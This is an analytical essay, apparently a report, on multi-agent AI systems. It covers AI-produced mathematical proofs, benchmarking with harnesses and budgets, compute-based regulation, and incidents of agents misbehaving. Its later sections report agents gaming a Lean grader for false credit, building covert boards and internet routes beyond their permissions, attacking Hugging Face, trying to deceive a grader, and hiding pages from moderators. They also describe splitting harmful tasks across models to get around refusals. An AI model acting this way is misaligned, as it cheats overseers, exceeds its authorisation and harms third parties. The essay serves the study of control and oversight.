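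Even by Anthropic's account, the search looks superhuman more in speed and coverage than in insight. A small human team had already made much the same finding, though it could not have read a database that large in a day.

### Google DeepMind's work on Cohen–Lenstra

A whole number breaks down into primes in only one way. In larger number systems called quadratic fields, this rule can fail, and the class group measures how badly. In 1984 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra made a set of predictions about class groups. They predicted that for imaginary quadratic fields, which are built from the square root of a negative number, the class group has on average 2 elements whose fifth power is the identity. Mathematicians call these elements the group's 5-torsion.

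Google DeepMind's agents proved in December 2026 that the average for fifth powers is exactly 2. Mathematicians had been unable to show even that it stays below some fixed limit, though Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn had proved the corresponding statement for third powers in 1971. Two multi-agent systems, Cogentic and Aletheia2, did the work using an internal version of Gemini 4, according to 凤凰网's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026). Cogentic also translated the main theorems into Lean, which accepted them.

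The one human collaborator was Carlo Pagano, a mathematician at Concordia University and a visiting researcher at DeepMind. He guided the work (Radar Digital, *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture*, 2026). *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Cogentic generated the arguments. Pagano could have guided the work without writing any of the proof, for example by choosing the problem and rejecting unpromising approaches. But such guidance may matter a great deal when most approaches fail.

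Other work by the same system suggests that it doesn't always need a guide. A week earlier, Google had posted six papers that Cogentic produced from problem statements alone, with no mathematician involved, according to 杨 (2026) in *谷歌研究院发布6篇由AI完成的数学论文，包含数论、博弈论、图论*. One gives a method for breaking large numbers into primes. Its guaranteed speed is in the same class as the standard method's expected speed and rests on no unproven assumptions, but the method is far too slow for practical use. Another concerns fast algorithms that look for a stable set of strategies in a two-player game, and lowers the error they can guarantee from more than a third to a fifth.

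The six papers are evidence against the idea that every such system needs a human expert. They don't show that Pagano was unnecessary, because the problems were different and some of the advances were small. It is unclear from either project whether one agent running Gemini 4 could have found the same proofs.

### Results credited to one model

Reports of some of the year's other well-known results name a model and don't mention a group. Smithsonian Magazine mentions two such results. An internal OpenAI model solved a problem that Paul Erdős posed in 1946, and Alpöge used an Anthropic model on the Jacobian conjecture.

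Erdős's problem is to find the largest number of pairs of points that can be exactly one unit apart among a given number of points on a plane. He conjectured that this number grows only slightly faster than the number of points. In May 2026 OpenAI's model disproved the conjecture, and The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof.

The Jacobian conjecture held that a map built from polynomials can always be undone by another such map if its Jacobian determinant, which measures how the map stretches space near each point, is the same non-zero number everywhere. By July 2026 a counterexample found with Claude Fable had shown that this is false in three or more dimensions. Checking the counterexample only requires calculating the determinant and finding two different inputs with the same output. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, Tao noted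 that it is extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search.

This makes the Jacobian result fairly good evidence of ability in the model. If blind guessing had almost no chance of success, extra attempts would help only a model that could already narrow the search. But Alpöge is an expert, and the choice of what to ask may have mattered as much as it did in the fluid problems.

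Both results came before the September run. If a single agent produced either one, a group was not the first to reach that level in mathematics, which counts against the weak aggregate claim. But crediting a result to "a model" doesn't show how many instances took part. People also credit the Navier–Stokes proof to OpenAI's new model, though the group that produced it had about 10,000 members.

Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, reports that OpenAI used an early version of Astra to solve ten problems that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Each solution cost less than $2,000, thousands of times less than the Navier–Stokes run, so solving a long-standing problem doesn't always take an enormous amount of computing. But Willison points out that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without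 success, so the success rate is unknown. The low cost also doesn't show that a single agent was enough, because $2,000 can pay for several.

In November, Alpöge used an internal AI model to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a central conjecture about prime numbers. Tao calls the proof enormous, and it exists only in Lean. Alpöge and the model get the credit, but the proof is probably too long for any single context window, so some harness must have stored its parts and fitted them together.

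The form of the answer may therefore be a better guide to what a problem requires than the number of agents that solved it. A counterexample can fit into one output, so a single instance can in principle produce it. A very long proof requires at least a harness with memory, and surveying billions of sequences within days requires many agents.

| Result | System and size | Verifier | Human role | Where the ability lay |
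|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with a smooth force | New OpenAI model, about 10,000 agents, 88 hours | Lean, after the agents had a proof | Chose the problems, moved agents, passed on the Euler solution and other groups' insights | Model and group can't be separated; the method built on published human work |
| Navier–Stokes without a force | Alpöge and Buckmaster, with heavy use of AI | Lean | Two experts led the work | In experts and AI together; their shares are unknown |
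| CRISPR-like enzyme system | About 950 Claude agents, 21 hours | Laboratory work, with the function still unknown | Chose the enzyme family and did the experiments; the extent of further guidance is disputed | Recognition in the model, coverage in the group |
| Cohen–Lenstra, fifth powers | Two multi-agent systems running Gemini 4 | Lean | One mathematician guided the agents | Model, group and guidance can't be separated |
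| Unit distance conjecture | Credited to an internal OpenAI model | Nine outside mathematicians | Checked the proof | Possibly in the model alone, but the credit doesn't prove it |
| Jacobian conjecture | Credited to Claude Fable, which Alpöge used | A short calculation | An expert used the model | Probably in the model to a large extent, since blind search would almost certainly fail |

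## How to measure a system made of many parts

Benchmark tables usually put a score next to the name of a model, much as news reports credit a theorem to one. But a bare model can't take most current tests. Somebody has to put it in a harness, decide how many instances to run, and set a budget of tokens, time or money. A score therefore depends on four things:

$$\text{score}=s(\text{model},\ \text{harness},\ \text{number of agents},\ \text{budget})$$

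Changing the harness or the budget can reverse the ranking of two models. In an invented example with 100 tasks, model A always solves 60 and never solves the other 40. Model B has an even chance of solving each of 90 tasks on any attempt, and never solves the other 10. An attempt takes an hour and the deadline is two hours, so each agent can make at most two attempts. If the harness has no checker, it submits one of the answers at random.

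| Agents | Attempts by each agent | Perfect checker | Model A solves | Model B solves, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Yes | 60 | 45 |
| 1 | 2 | No | 60 | 45 |
| 1 | 2 | Yes | 60 | 67.5 |
| 4 | 2 | Yes | 60 | 89.6 |

Adding a second attempt to a system with a checker puts B ahead, as does adding a checker to a system with two attempts. Replacing A with B loses 15 tasks in the first row and gains almost 30 in the last, so a single number can't describe the effect of choosing one model over the other. The result also depends on whether the budget is measured in attempts or money. If B costs twice as much per attempt, the money for two attempts by A buys only one by B, and A leads again.

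Real differences can be just as large, as they were for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 when the harness kept its earlier reasoning.

An evaluator can report the whole curve of score against spending, but most readers want one number. In July 2026, METR described two ways to get one. The first is the score at which extra spending stops helping, which doesn't exist if the score keeps rising. The second is the lowest spending that reaches a fixed score, which doesn't exist if the system never reaches it. The two measures can also rank systems differently. With a checker, B levels off at 90 tasks and A at 60, but A reaches 60 in one attempt and B needs two.

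METR (2026) also proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which humans become more cost-effective than AI agents. Its example is the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible, where each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. The expenditure horizon suits systems made of many parts because it needs only the total cost and the result, so it can't show which part produced the result.

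### A formula that applies to anything with inputs and outputs

A more ambitious approach is to define intelligence without choosing particular tests. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, treat it as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In their framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, the agent replies with an action, and the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible. Its universal intelligence is

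$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}V_\mu^\pi$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, represented as a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action after any history of observations, rewards and actions.
- $\mu$ is one environment, such as a game or a puzzle.
- $E$ is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
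- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much.

The sum $\Upsilon$ is high for an agent that does well in many environments, especially simple ones. Deep Blue gets a very low value because it plays superb chess but can do nothing else. Nobody can calculate $\Upsilon$ exactly, since no program can compute $K$ for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg, 2011) explored whether an approximation could serve as a practical test.

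The formula places no limits on what happens inside the agent, which could even be a person pressing buttons on a keyboard. It can therefore give a value for a model, an agent in a harness, a group of 10,000 agents or a company. But someone first has to decide where the system ends and its environment begins.

One of Legg and Hutter's environments gives a reward whenever the agent's action differs from its previous one. A model with no information about earlier turns can do no better than choose at random, so it can expect about half the reward. If a harness shows the model its last action, the model can collect all of the reward. Whether this makes the system more intelligent depends on what we count as the agent. If the agent includes the harness, it does better in this environment than the model alone. If the harness is part of the environment, the agent is the same as before but in an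 easier environment. Its $\Upsilon$ hasn't changed, because $E$ already included environments that show the agent its last action.

The formula also ignores how long an agent takes to choose an action, because the environment waits for the agent to act. A group that makes the same decisions as one instance, but faster, gets the same value. $\Upsilon$ therefore suits the strong aggregate claim, which concerns what a lone system could do with unlimited time, but it is a poor guide to problems with deadlines. Legg and Hutter also co-wrote the Google DeepMind report on superintelligence (Genewein et al.), which bases its theory on this kind of universal AI but adds a time limit to its practical threshold.

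### Whether human groups have a general intelligence

Psychologists have tried to measure groups directly. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a general factor, $g$. In 2010, Anita Woolley, Christopher Chabris and colleagues reported in *Science* that groups have a similar factor, which they called $c$. They gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming and negotiating over limited resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others. In the first of their two studies, a single factor accounted for 43% of the variation in scores, and the next largest factor accounted for only 18%.

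The factor also predicted how well the groups later played draughts against a computer, while the average intelligence of the members and the intelligence of the best member were poor predictors. Groups scored higher on $c$ when their members were better at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, when members shared the conversation more evenly, and when they included more women. Woolley and colleagues attributed the last effect largely to women's higher scores on the emotion-reading test.

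In 2017, Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta ran three studies with 312 people and got a very different result. Individual intelligence accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups, and they found no evidence that turn-taking or the number of women had an effect. That year, Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed the earlier data and argued that the correlations between tasks were too weak to establish a general factor. They pointed out that some of the pattern could have come from groups that made little effort on any task.

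Woolley and two colleagues defended the factor in a published reply. In 2021, Christoph Riedl, Woolley and others published the largest response, which combined 22 studies covering 1,356 groups and 5,279 people. They again found a general factor, and how a group worked together predicted it better than its members' skill did. They had much more data than the critics, but two of them had also led the original study, so this was not an independent check. Groups probably differ in a fairly general way, but the role of individual intelligence remains in dispute.

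That dispute affects how evaluators should test AI collectives. If members' ability explains nearly all of a group's performance, evaluators can test the model and largely predict how the group will do, but if the way members work together matters more, they have to test each arrangement. The experiments by Kim and colleagues favour the second view for AI, since the same kinds of group that helped with financial analysis did badly in Minecraft. Even a well-established $c$ would only rank groups against each other, and wouldn't show that any group can do more than its best member.

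### How evaluators choose a harness and a budget

METR's 50% time horizon is probably the best-known measure of what AI agents can do. In METR's November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the group chose harnesses and budgets for the tasks it used earlier in 2026:

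1. Evaluators try the model on a small set of development tasks, choose a suitable harness and fix failures that have nothing to do with ability.
2. They run this combination six times on each task in a separate, larger test set, with limits on tokens and time.
3. They check whether any runs succeeded by cheating and whether the token budget was large enough.
4. They fit a curve of the success rate against the time a human expert needs, and find the task length at which it crosses 50%.

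Evaluators can avoid fitting the harness to the test by using separate tasks to choose it. But the result is still for the model combined with the harness chosen for it, even if the chart shows only the model's name.

In February 2026, METR tested how much the choice of harness matters by comparing two of its own, ReAct and Triframe, with Claude Code and Codex. ReAct is a simple loop in which the agent acts, sees the result and acts again. Triframe uses one call to the model to suggest a strategy before every action, several others to propose actions, and more to rate the proposals. METR hasn't specifically optimised either harness for one family of models, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI have optimised Claude Code and Codex for their own models. METR found no significant difference in time horizon between Claude Code and ReAct with Claude Opus 4.5, or between Codex and Triframe with GPT-5.

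The budgets were 8 million tokens per attempt for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed its preliminary result, so a shortage of tokens probably wasn't limiting its performance. The choice of harness may still have mattered, because early measurements suggested that Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe. Triframe makes many model calls to choose each action, so GPT-5's published horizon arguably describes a small group of model instances.

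METR's definition of a task also leaves out work that large groups excel at. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, and finding a few words in a ten-million-word text doesn't count as a long task either. This is sensible because anyone could divide such work among many people. But the Claude agents' search through DNA databases was largely work of this kind, so a time horizon would leave out much of what the group added.

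The human comparison is also narrow, because it is with one skilled professional who is new to the project and has about five years' experience on average. A system could beat that person at every task in the set and still be far from outperforming a research field.

Time horizons are less exact than they look because the human times behind them are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, though the rate of progress was much more stable. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that equal ratios don't represent equal progress, since going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

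Evaluators looking for dangers want to know the most a model can do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks, therefore calls for tests with the best available harness and a version of the model that rarely refuses requests. Any result is still a lower bound, because someone may build a better harness later.

Developers usually know more than outside evaluators about how to get the best performance from a model. When METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it relied partly on what OpenAI told it about how to do this. For Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) combined its own tests with a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic researcher. Information from developers is useful, but evaluators can't easily confirm it.

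Another method is to measure people and AI together and change only the model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a model. METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight. The result is a good estimate of how much a better model helps a person, but it doesn't show how well either model would do alone.

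### What a saturated benchmark can still show

In September 2026, QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI. The best score was about 5% when the tier appeared in July 2025, and Epoch now considers the tier saturated. Epoch has usually run FrontierMath with a single agent that can execute Python code within a token limit. If Astra had a similar harness, its score is strong evidence that the ability lies mostly in the model, because Astra did not have the help of a large group or an elaborate division of labour.

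The same benchmark is now almost useless for comparing systems, because no harness or group can add more than 2.4 percentage points to Astra's score. Ten thousand agents would score barely higher than one on Tier 4, even if they could solve far more problems outside it.

Time horizons become unreliable for a similar reason. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was so wide because the model could complete nearly all the tasks. If a harness doubled the horizon, the change could easily go unnoticed within that interval.

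A nearly perfect score also doesn't show that a system is ready for other work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for employees, although two led Epoch's index of general capability.

### How to recognise a patchwork AGI

Evaluators can at least run a benchmark on a system that one company controls. Patchwork AGI might instead emerge gradually from agents that belong to many owners, with no clear moment of arrival. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for a network that routinely solves tasks that none of its agents can solve alone, across enough fields to count as general intelligence. They propose three things to watch:

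- how complex the tasks are that the most capable groups of agents can complete
- how often new collaborations between agents produce new kinds of ability
- whether parts of the network settle into stable subgroups that exchange a lot of information, which they call "intelligence cores"

The main criterion is good because it compares the network with its own members, as the aggregate claim requires, but applying it takes a lot of work. Evaluators have to test each agent alone, with enough time and tokens for a fair comparison, and decide which tools it may keep. They then have to test groups of agents, and a network of 1,000 agents contains 499,500 possible pairs and more than 166 million possible groups of three. Its owners can also replace any agent overnight, which may require new tests.

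The other problem is access, because perhaps nobody can see the whole network. Owners can see their own agents' work, and a cloud provider can see how much computing its customers use. An outsider could test the network by hiring agents on the open market and giving them hard tasks. Success would show that the network has the ability, but failure might only mean that the outsider had hired the wrong agents.

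Patterns of communication are easier to observe but ambiguous. A stable subgroup with heavy traffic could be an intelligence core or just a payment service that every agent uses. These patterns are therefore more useful for deciding where to test than for concluding that a patchwork AGI exists.

### Legal thresholds based on training compute

Lawmakers need a measure they can apply before anyone knows what a system can do, and many have chosen the amount of computing used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (basic calculations). The model's provider then has to evaluate it, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, including those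 used for later fine-tuning.

Training compute has advantages as a trigger because a developer can estimate it in advance and measure it fairly objectively, and models trained with more of it tend to be more capable. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that regulators should use it as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve closer study, not as a measure of risk in itself.

But the thresholds don't include the computing a system uses when it runs. A language model performs roughly two operations per active parameter for each token. OpenAI's agents used 130 billion tokens on the Navier–Stokes problem. If their model had 500 billion active parameters, which is only a guess, the run took about $1.3\times10^{23}$ operations. That is just over 1% of the European threshold for training and about 0.1% of the Californian one. Starting 10,000 agents instead of one would barely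 change the total even if the laws counted running compute.

This gap matters little when the model is already over the threshold, as OpenAI's probably was, but it matters more for a group of smaller models. Ten models that each took $5\times10^{24}$ operations to train would all be below the European threshold, although their combined total would be five times the threshold. A better harness can also make a model more capable years after its developer has finished counting operations.

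Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and it may consider factors such as the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The EU's code of practice for these models calls for providers to test them with harnesses like those they expect people to use. But the duties fall on each model's provider, who may not know that a customer has combined it with other models. The Act has separate rules for finished AI systems, but these depend mostly on what the system is used for, such as hiring or credit scoring, and not on how capable the whole system is.

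### Regulating companies instead of models

In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed applying the rules to the largest AI developers instead of to individual models. These developers could be identified by, for example, their annual spending on AI research and development. Ball and Ramakrishnan think many of the risks come from what a company does as a whole, including how it protects its research and how it uses models it hasn't released. SB 53 already takes this approach in part, because its heaviest duties apply only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

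This approach suits composite systems that one company builds and runs. The company's duties would cover its models, harnesses and internal groups of agents together, so nobody would have to decide which of these has the dangerous ability. Evaluators have begun to assess whole companies. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR assessed how far AI speeds up research across the company. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so the public can see METR's conclusions but can't check much of the reasoning.

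One objection is that spending is also only a proxy for danger. A small firm could download a strong open-weight model, build a good harness and rent enough computers to run thousands of agents without spending much on research. A large company might face heavy duties even though its AI products are harmless. A company near the limit could also stay under it by moving some of its work to a partner, unless the law counted related firms' spending together.

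Lawmakers could partly solve this by using both triggers, so that a small firm with a very capable model would still be covered. But neither trigger would cover a group of modest agents from hundreds of small firms, because no single model or company in it would be large enough to qualify.

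## How groups of agents have misbehaved, and how they might be controlled

Several groups of agents disobeyed their instructions in 2026 and left detailed records. These are the best evidence so far on whether a group is easier or harder to control than a single AI system.

### How cheating spread through 100 copies of one model

*DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026) describes an experiment that Google DeepMind set up to see how a large group of agents collaborates. The 100 agents, all running Gemini 3.1 Pro, tried to prove 71 conjectures in Lean. Each had its own workspace and mathematical persona. They could post on a public board, message each other privately, and read a shared library of every proof the grader had accepted. Google DeepMind told the agents not to cheat and warned that any attempt would earn no credit, but only the grader enforced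 this.

In the first 57 minutes, the agents properly solved 37 problems. Then an agent called prover-theta found that it could change what the symbols in a theorem meant without changing the text, so that the grader accepted a trivial proof. All the agents could see the trick in the library, and within 27 minutes the group had used it to get false credit for the other 34 problems, bringing its score to a perfect 71.

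Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, gives the researchers' breakdown of the agents:

| Type | Share | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Used the flaw despite their instructions |
| Converts | 5% | Hesitated at first, then used it |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused to use it and objected |
| Unaware | 62% | Never learned of it |

Only 38 agents knew how to cheat, and 14 of them (about 37%) did. Some agents that switched to cheating saw false proofs pass the grader and concluded that the warning was a bluff. Others saw that solved problems left the pool, so an honest agent's work was wasted if a cheater submitted a false proof first.

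The whistleblowers' responses varied. Prover-beta filed bug reports and stopped proving theorems until the organisers restored fair conditions. Prover-rho called the event "a sham" on the public board. Prover-phi suspected that the run was a test of the agents' alignment and asked the organisers to cancel the false credits and reopen the problems. Several agents proposed repairs to the grader. But none of them could remove a false proof, and nobody was actively watching the private channel for complaints.

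This experiment shows that weights alone don't predict what an agent will do. The agents had identical weights, but output also depends on context, and they had different personas, histories and messages. Training probably gave the model several tendencies, such as finishing tasks and obeying rules, and each agent's situation determined which one it followed. Another possible explanation is that the agents all wanted credit and differed only in whether they expected punishment. That fits the converts, who began to cheat after seeing others succeed, but it fits prover-beta's boycott less well, because an agent that stops work earns no credit.

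Testing a few copies alone therefore can't show how a thousand of them will behave together. But copies don't automatically side with each other against the rules. This was a single run, so the percentages could be quite different in another.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, some AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing how well they could exploit software flaws. OpenAI's technical report, which CyberScoop quotes, calls the break-in the first known unauthorised attack by an "automated agent collective".

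OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the behaviour to training in May. OpenAI had not allowed these agents to communicate or use the internet, but one left a note for others on an internal server that supplies software packages. Agents gradually turned the server into a message board and a route to the internet. In early July their traffic crashed it. The security team rebuilt the server, which happened to erase the board, but the leaders of the response did not yet understand how agents had been using the server. Testing resumed, and by 8 July the agents had made a new board.

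Many of the test's tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the incident. Agents given such tasks and very large budgets kept looking for ways to cheat.

OpenAI gave outside investigators the messages and about 1,300 records of individual agents. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the board within a week, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that 700 had joined the attack. About 95% of the agents ran an internal research model, and most of the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. One coordinator sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. The agents also developed mailboxes and requests to hold or veto an action, and they adopted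 digital signatures after one agent accidentally impersonated another.

Within hours, the agents found a general way to produce the required answers. But they wrongly concluded that the grader would also read their records to check how they got those answers, and they spent days looking for ways to deceive it. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI's version didn't check how the answers were produced, so the effort didn't raise the agents' scores.

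The investigators judge that the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. One example is learning what the grader does after an agent submits its answer, which the agent never sees because it shuts down on submitting. Some agents agreed to risk failing their own tasks and left programs behind that would report on the grader to the board. The group did more than speed up the work, because no single run could have collected and used that information. But one agent could have done so over several runs if its harness had kept the reports, so the group may have been necessary only because the agents had no other lasting memory.

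*Minsky’s Society of Mind & The OpenAI — Hugging Face Hack* (Ananthaswamy, 2026) compares the agents to termites, which are a few millimetres long and together build nests six or seven metres high. A lone termite, like one of Minsky's processes, can do very little, but some of these agents found serious security flaws by themselves.

The group was not very coherent. Some agents ignored requests to pause and blocked others' work, and some refused to take part because they judged the attack unethical. Still, over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main phase joined in. One agent hesitated because the attack went beyond its task, then continued when another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. It treated the post as authorisation, although the other agent had no authority to give it.

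In the DeepMind experiment, by contrast, most of the agents that knew about the cheating objected. The difference could come from the models, the impossible tasks or the pressure from other agents, and neither case had a control group to separate these causes. OpenAI also found later that the model's tendency to attack infrastructure in this test could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual harness and instructions.

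### The German wiki

OpenAI's agents had already used a public website in a similar way. Their task required looking things up online, and they were allowed to read the web but not write to it. They found a way to post anyway, and shared answers and ways around their restrictions on DseWiki, a little-used German site for programmers. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 18,000 messages under 3,700 names. The number of agents is unknown because they chose their own names and could have used several.

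According to Willison's timeline, the first posts appeared on 24 May, and a moderator cleaned them up on 2 June. In the week from 16 June, agents made about 13,000 edits. When they noticed that a moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, they made backup copies with names at the end of the alphabet. Activity fell to zero on 22 June, probably because OpenAI stopped the agents, but there was one more burst in early July.

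Although OpenAI could stop its agents, their notes stayed on someone else's website, where later agents could find them. The moderator could delete pages but couldn't stop the agents. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers have kept finding other sites where agents had gathered.

The public learned of the wiki in September, after Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd searched the web for traces of agents. OpenAI told Reuters that the activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and so did not belong in its report on that incident. It has since said it is working out when and how to disclose such cases.

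### Drexler's case that AI systems can check one another

Groups of agents may still be controllable despite these incidents. In his 2019 report on AI services, Drexler argued that people could get trustworthy answers from very capable systems without trusting any one of them. A later essay, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, adapts this argument to large projects. Under its proposal, some systems suggest plans, others criticise them, and people choose among them. Specialised agents then carry out small steps with limited budgets while separate systems monitor them and report to people.

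The obvious worry is that the systems will collude against the people. Drexler lists six conditions that make this harder, and the Hugging Face group met only the first:

| Condition that makes collusion harder | Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|
| Many agents have to take part | About 1,200 agents used the board |
| A single defector ruins the plan | Agents refused, and the others carried on |
| The agents have different histories and opposed aims | Nearly all ran one model, on similar tasks |
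| Information flows only through limited channels | Any agent that found the board could use it |
| Each agent makes one decision and sees little of what others do | Agents exchanged messages for days |
| The agents lack a shared picture of their situation | The board gave them one |

The incident doesn't refute Drexler, because nobody had designed the group to resist collusion. But it shows that having many agents offers little protection when some of them can carry out a plan without the rest.

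A common objection is that if 20 systems are much smarter than people and all benefit from cooperating with each other, they will find a way to do so that people did not foresee. Drexler replies that a system can do a task well without having lasting goals of its own. A fixed model that answers one question and remembers nothing cannot benefit from a later deal. This is plausible for a service that checks a design, but less so for agents that run for weeks with shared notes, a setup that gives developers some of their best results. Two debaters may also be able to collude more easily than a large and varied set of critics.

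If each critic who sees a cheat reports it 63% of the time, as the informed agents did in DeepMind's experiment, and five critics decide independently, all five stay silent only about 0.7% of the time. This protects people only if one report is enough to stop the work, and DeepMind's 24 whistleblowers could not stop anything. But if every critic has a veto and each wrongly objects to 2% of good work, five critics block about 10% of it and 100 block about 87%.

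Separate agents also have to exchange messages and ask for permissions, and people can inspect both. The outside investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, yet they reconstructed who gave assignments, how ideas spread and when agents joined the attack. Nobody can yet read the internal calculations of a single large model in that much detail. Clark suggests giving agents an official place to communicate, since they tend to build their own otherwise. People would then at least know where to look, although agents could still communicate elsewhere.

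### What can go wrong between safe agents

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, divides the dangers into three kinds. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal get in each other's way, as when some of the Hugging Face attackers blocked others' work. Conflict arises when agents' goals differ. Collusion is cooperation that people don't want. The paper also lists seven risk factors, including unequal information, selection pressure and the emergence of new agents at the group level.

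One of its case studies shows why reading messages is not enough. Many German petrol stations began using pricing software around 2017. The economist Stephanie Assad and colleagues found that the software raised profit margins only at stations that had competitors. Where exactly two stations competed, margins rose only if both used the software. This suggests that the programs learned not to undercut each other, which they can do just by watching prices, without sending any messages for an inspector to find.

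Checking is also weaker when the checker is a copy of the system it checks. As with voting, adding more copies as critics doesn't remove the errors they share. Wijk and colleagues had too many records to read themselves, so they spent about $400,000 on having GPT-5.6 Sol agents review them. Sol often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. It was also one of the models involved in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

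Agents that are safe separately can be unsafe together, even if none of them makes a mistake. Suppose one agent can read customers' medical records but can't send anything outside the company, and another can send email but can't read the records. These restrictions prevent a leak until the first agent passes the second a summary of the records, which the second could email out because it doesn't recognise the summary as private. To prevent this, the company has to control what passes between the agents as well as what each one may do.

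People can exploit such combinations deliberately. Jørgensen and colleagues cite 2024 work by Erik Jones and others in which individually harmless abilities combine into a cyberattack. An attacker gives the hard but innocent-looking parts of a job to a capable model that refuses harmful requests, and the simple harmful parts to a weaker model that doesn't. Testing the capable model alone would miss this, because each request looks acceptable.

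### Four layers of defence

Tomašev and colleagues accept that a group of agents can be unsafe even if each agent is safe. But they think a group may still be easier to govern than one general AI, because people could regulate visible dealings between agents instead of trying to align a hidden thought process. They propose that agents work in controlled markets with four layers of protection.

The first layer is *market design*. For example, an agent could have to deposit a bond before it takes on risky work, and lose it if an independent AI overseer finds misconduct. If cheating gains the agent $g$ when nobody notices, costs it the bond $S$ when somebody does, and has a probability $d$ of detection, the bond deters cheating when

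$$dS>(1-d)g$$

With a 10% chance of detection, the bond has to be more than nine times the possible gain. The DeepMind agents that began to cheat after deciding that the threatened penalty would not be enforced are evidence that incentives of this kind matter. But no bond would have deterred them while the grader accepted false proofs, because an agent that expects the chance of detection, $d$, to be zero expects to lose nothing by cheating. Safety checks also add costs, so careful agents may lose business to careless ones, much as DeepMind's honest agents lost problems to those that cheated.

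The second layer, *baseline agent safety*, sets standards that each agent must meet before entering the market, such as resisting manipulation by other agents. The agent that took "GO" for authorisation shows why this standard is necessary, and OpenAI is now training models to distrust unauthorised instructions. OpenAI's hundredfold improvement with the normal harness shows how much safer the same model can become. But even if better safeguards cut the share of agents that would start an attack from one in 100 to one in 10,000, a test with 30,000 agents, roughly the scale of OpenAI's, would still contain about three of them. The first message on the July board came from a single agent.

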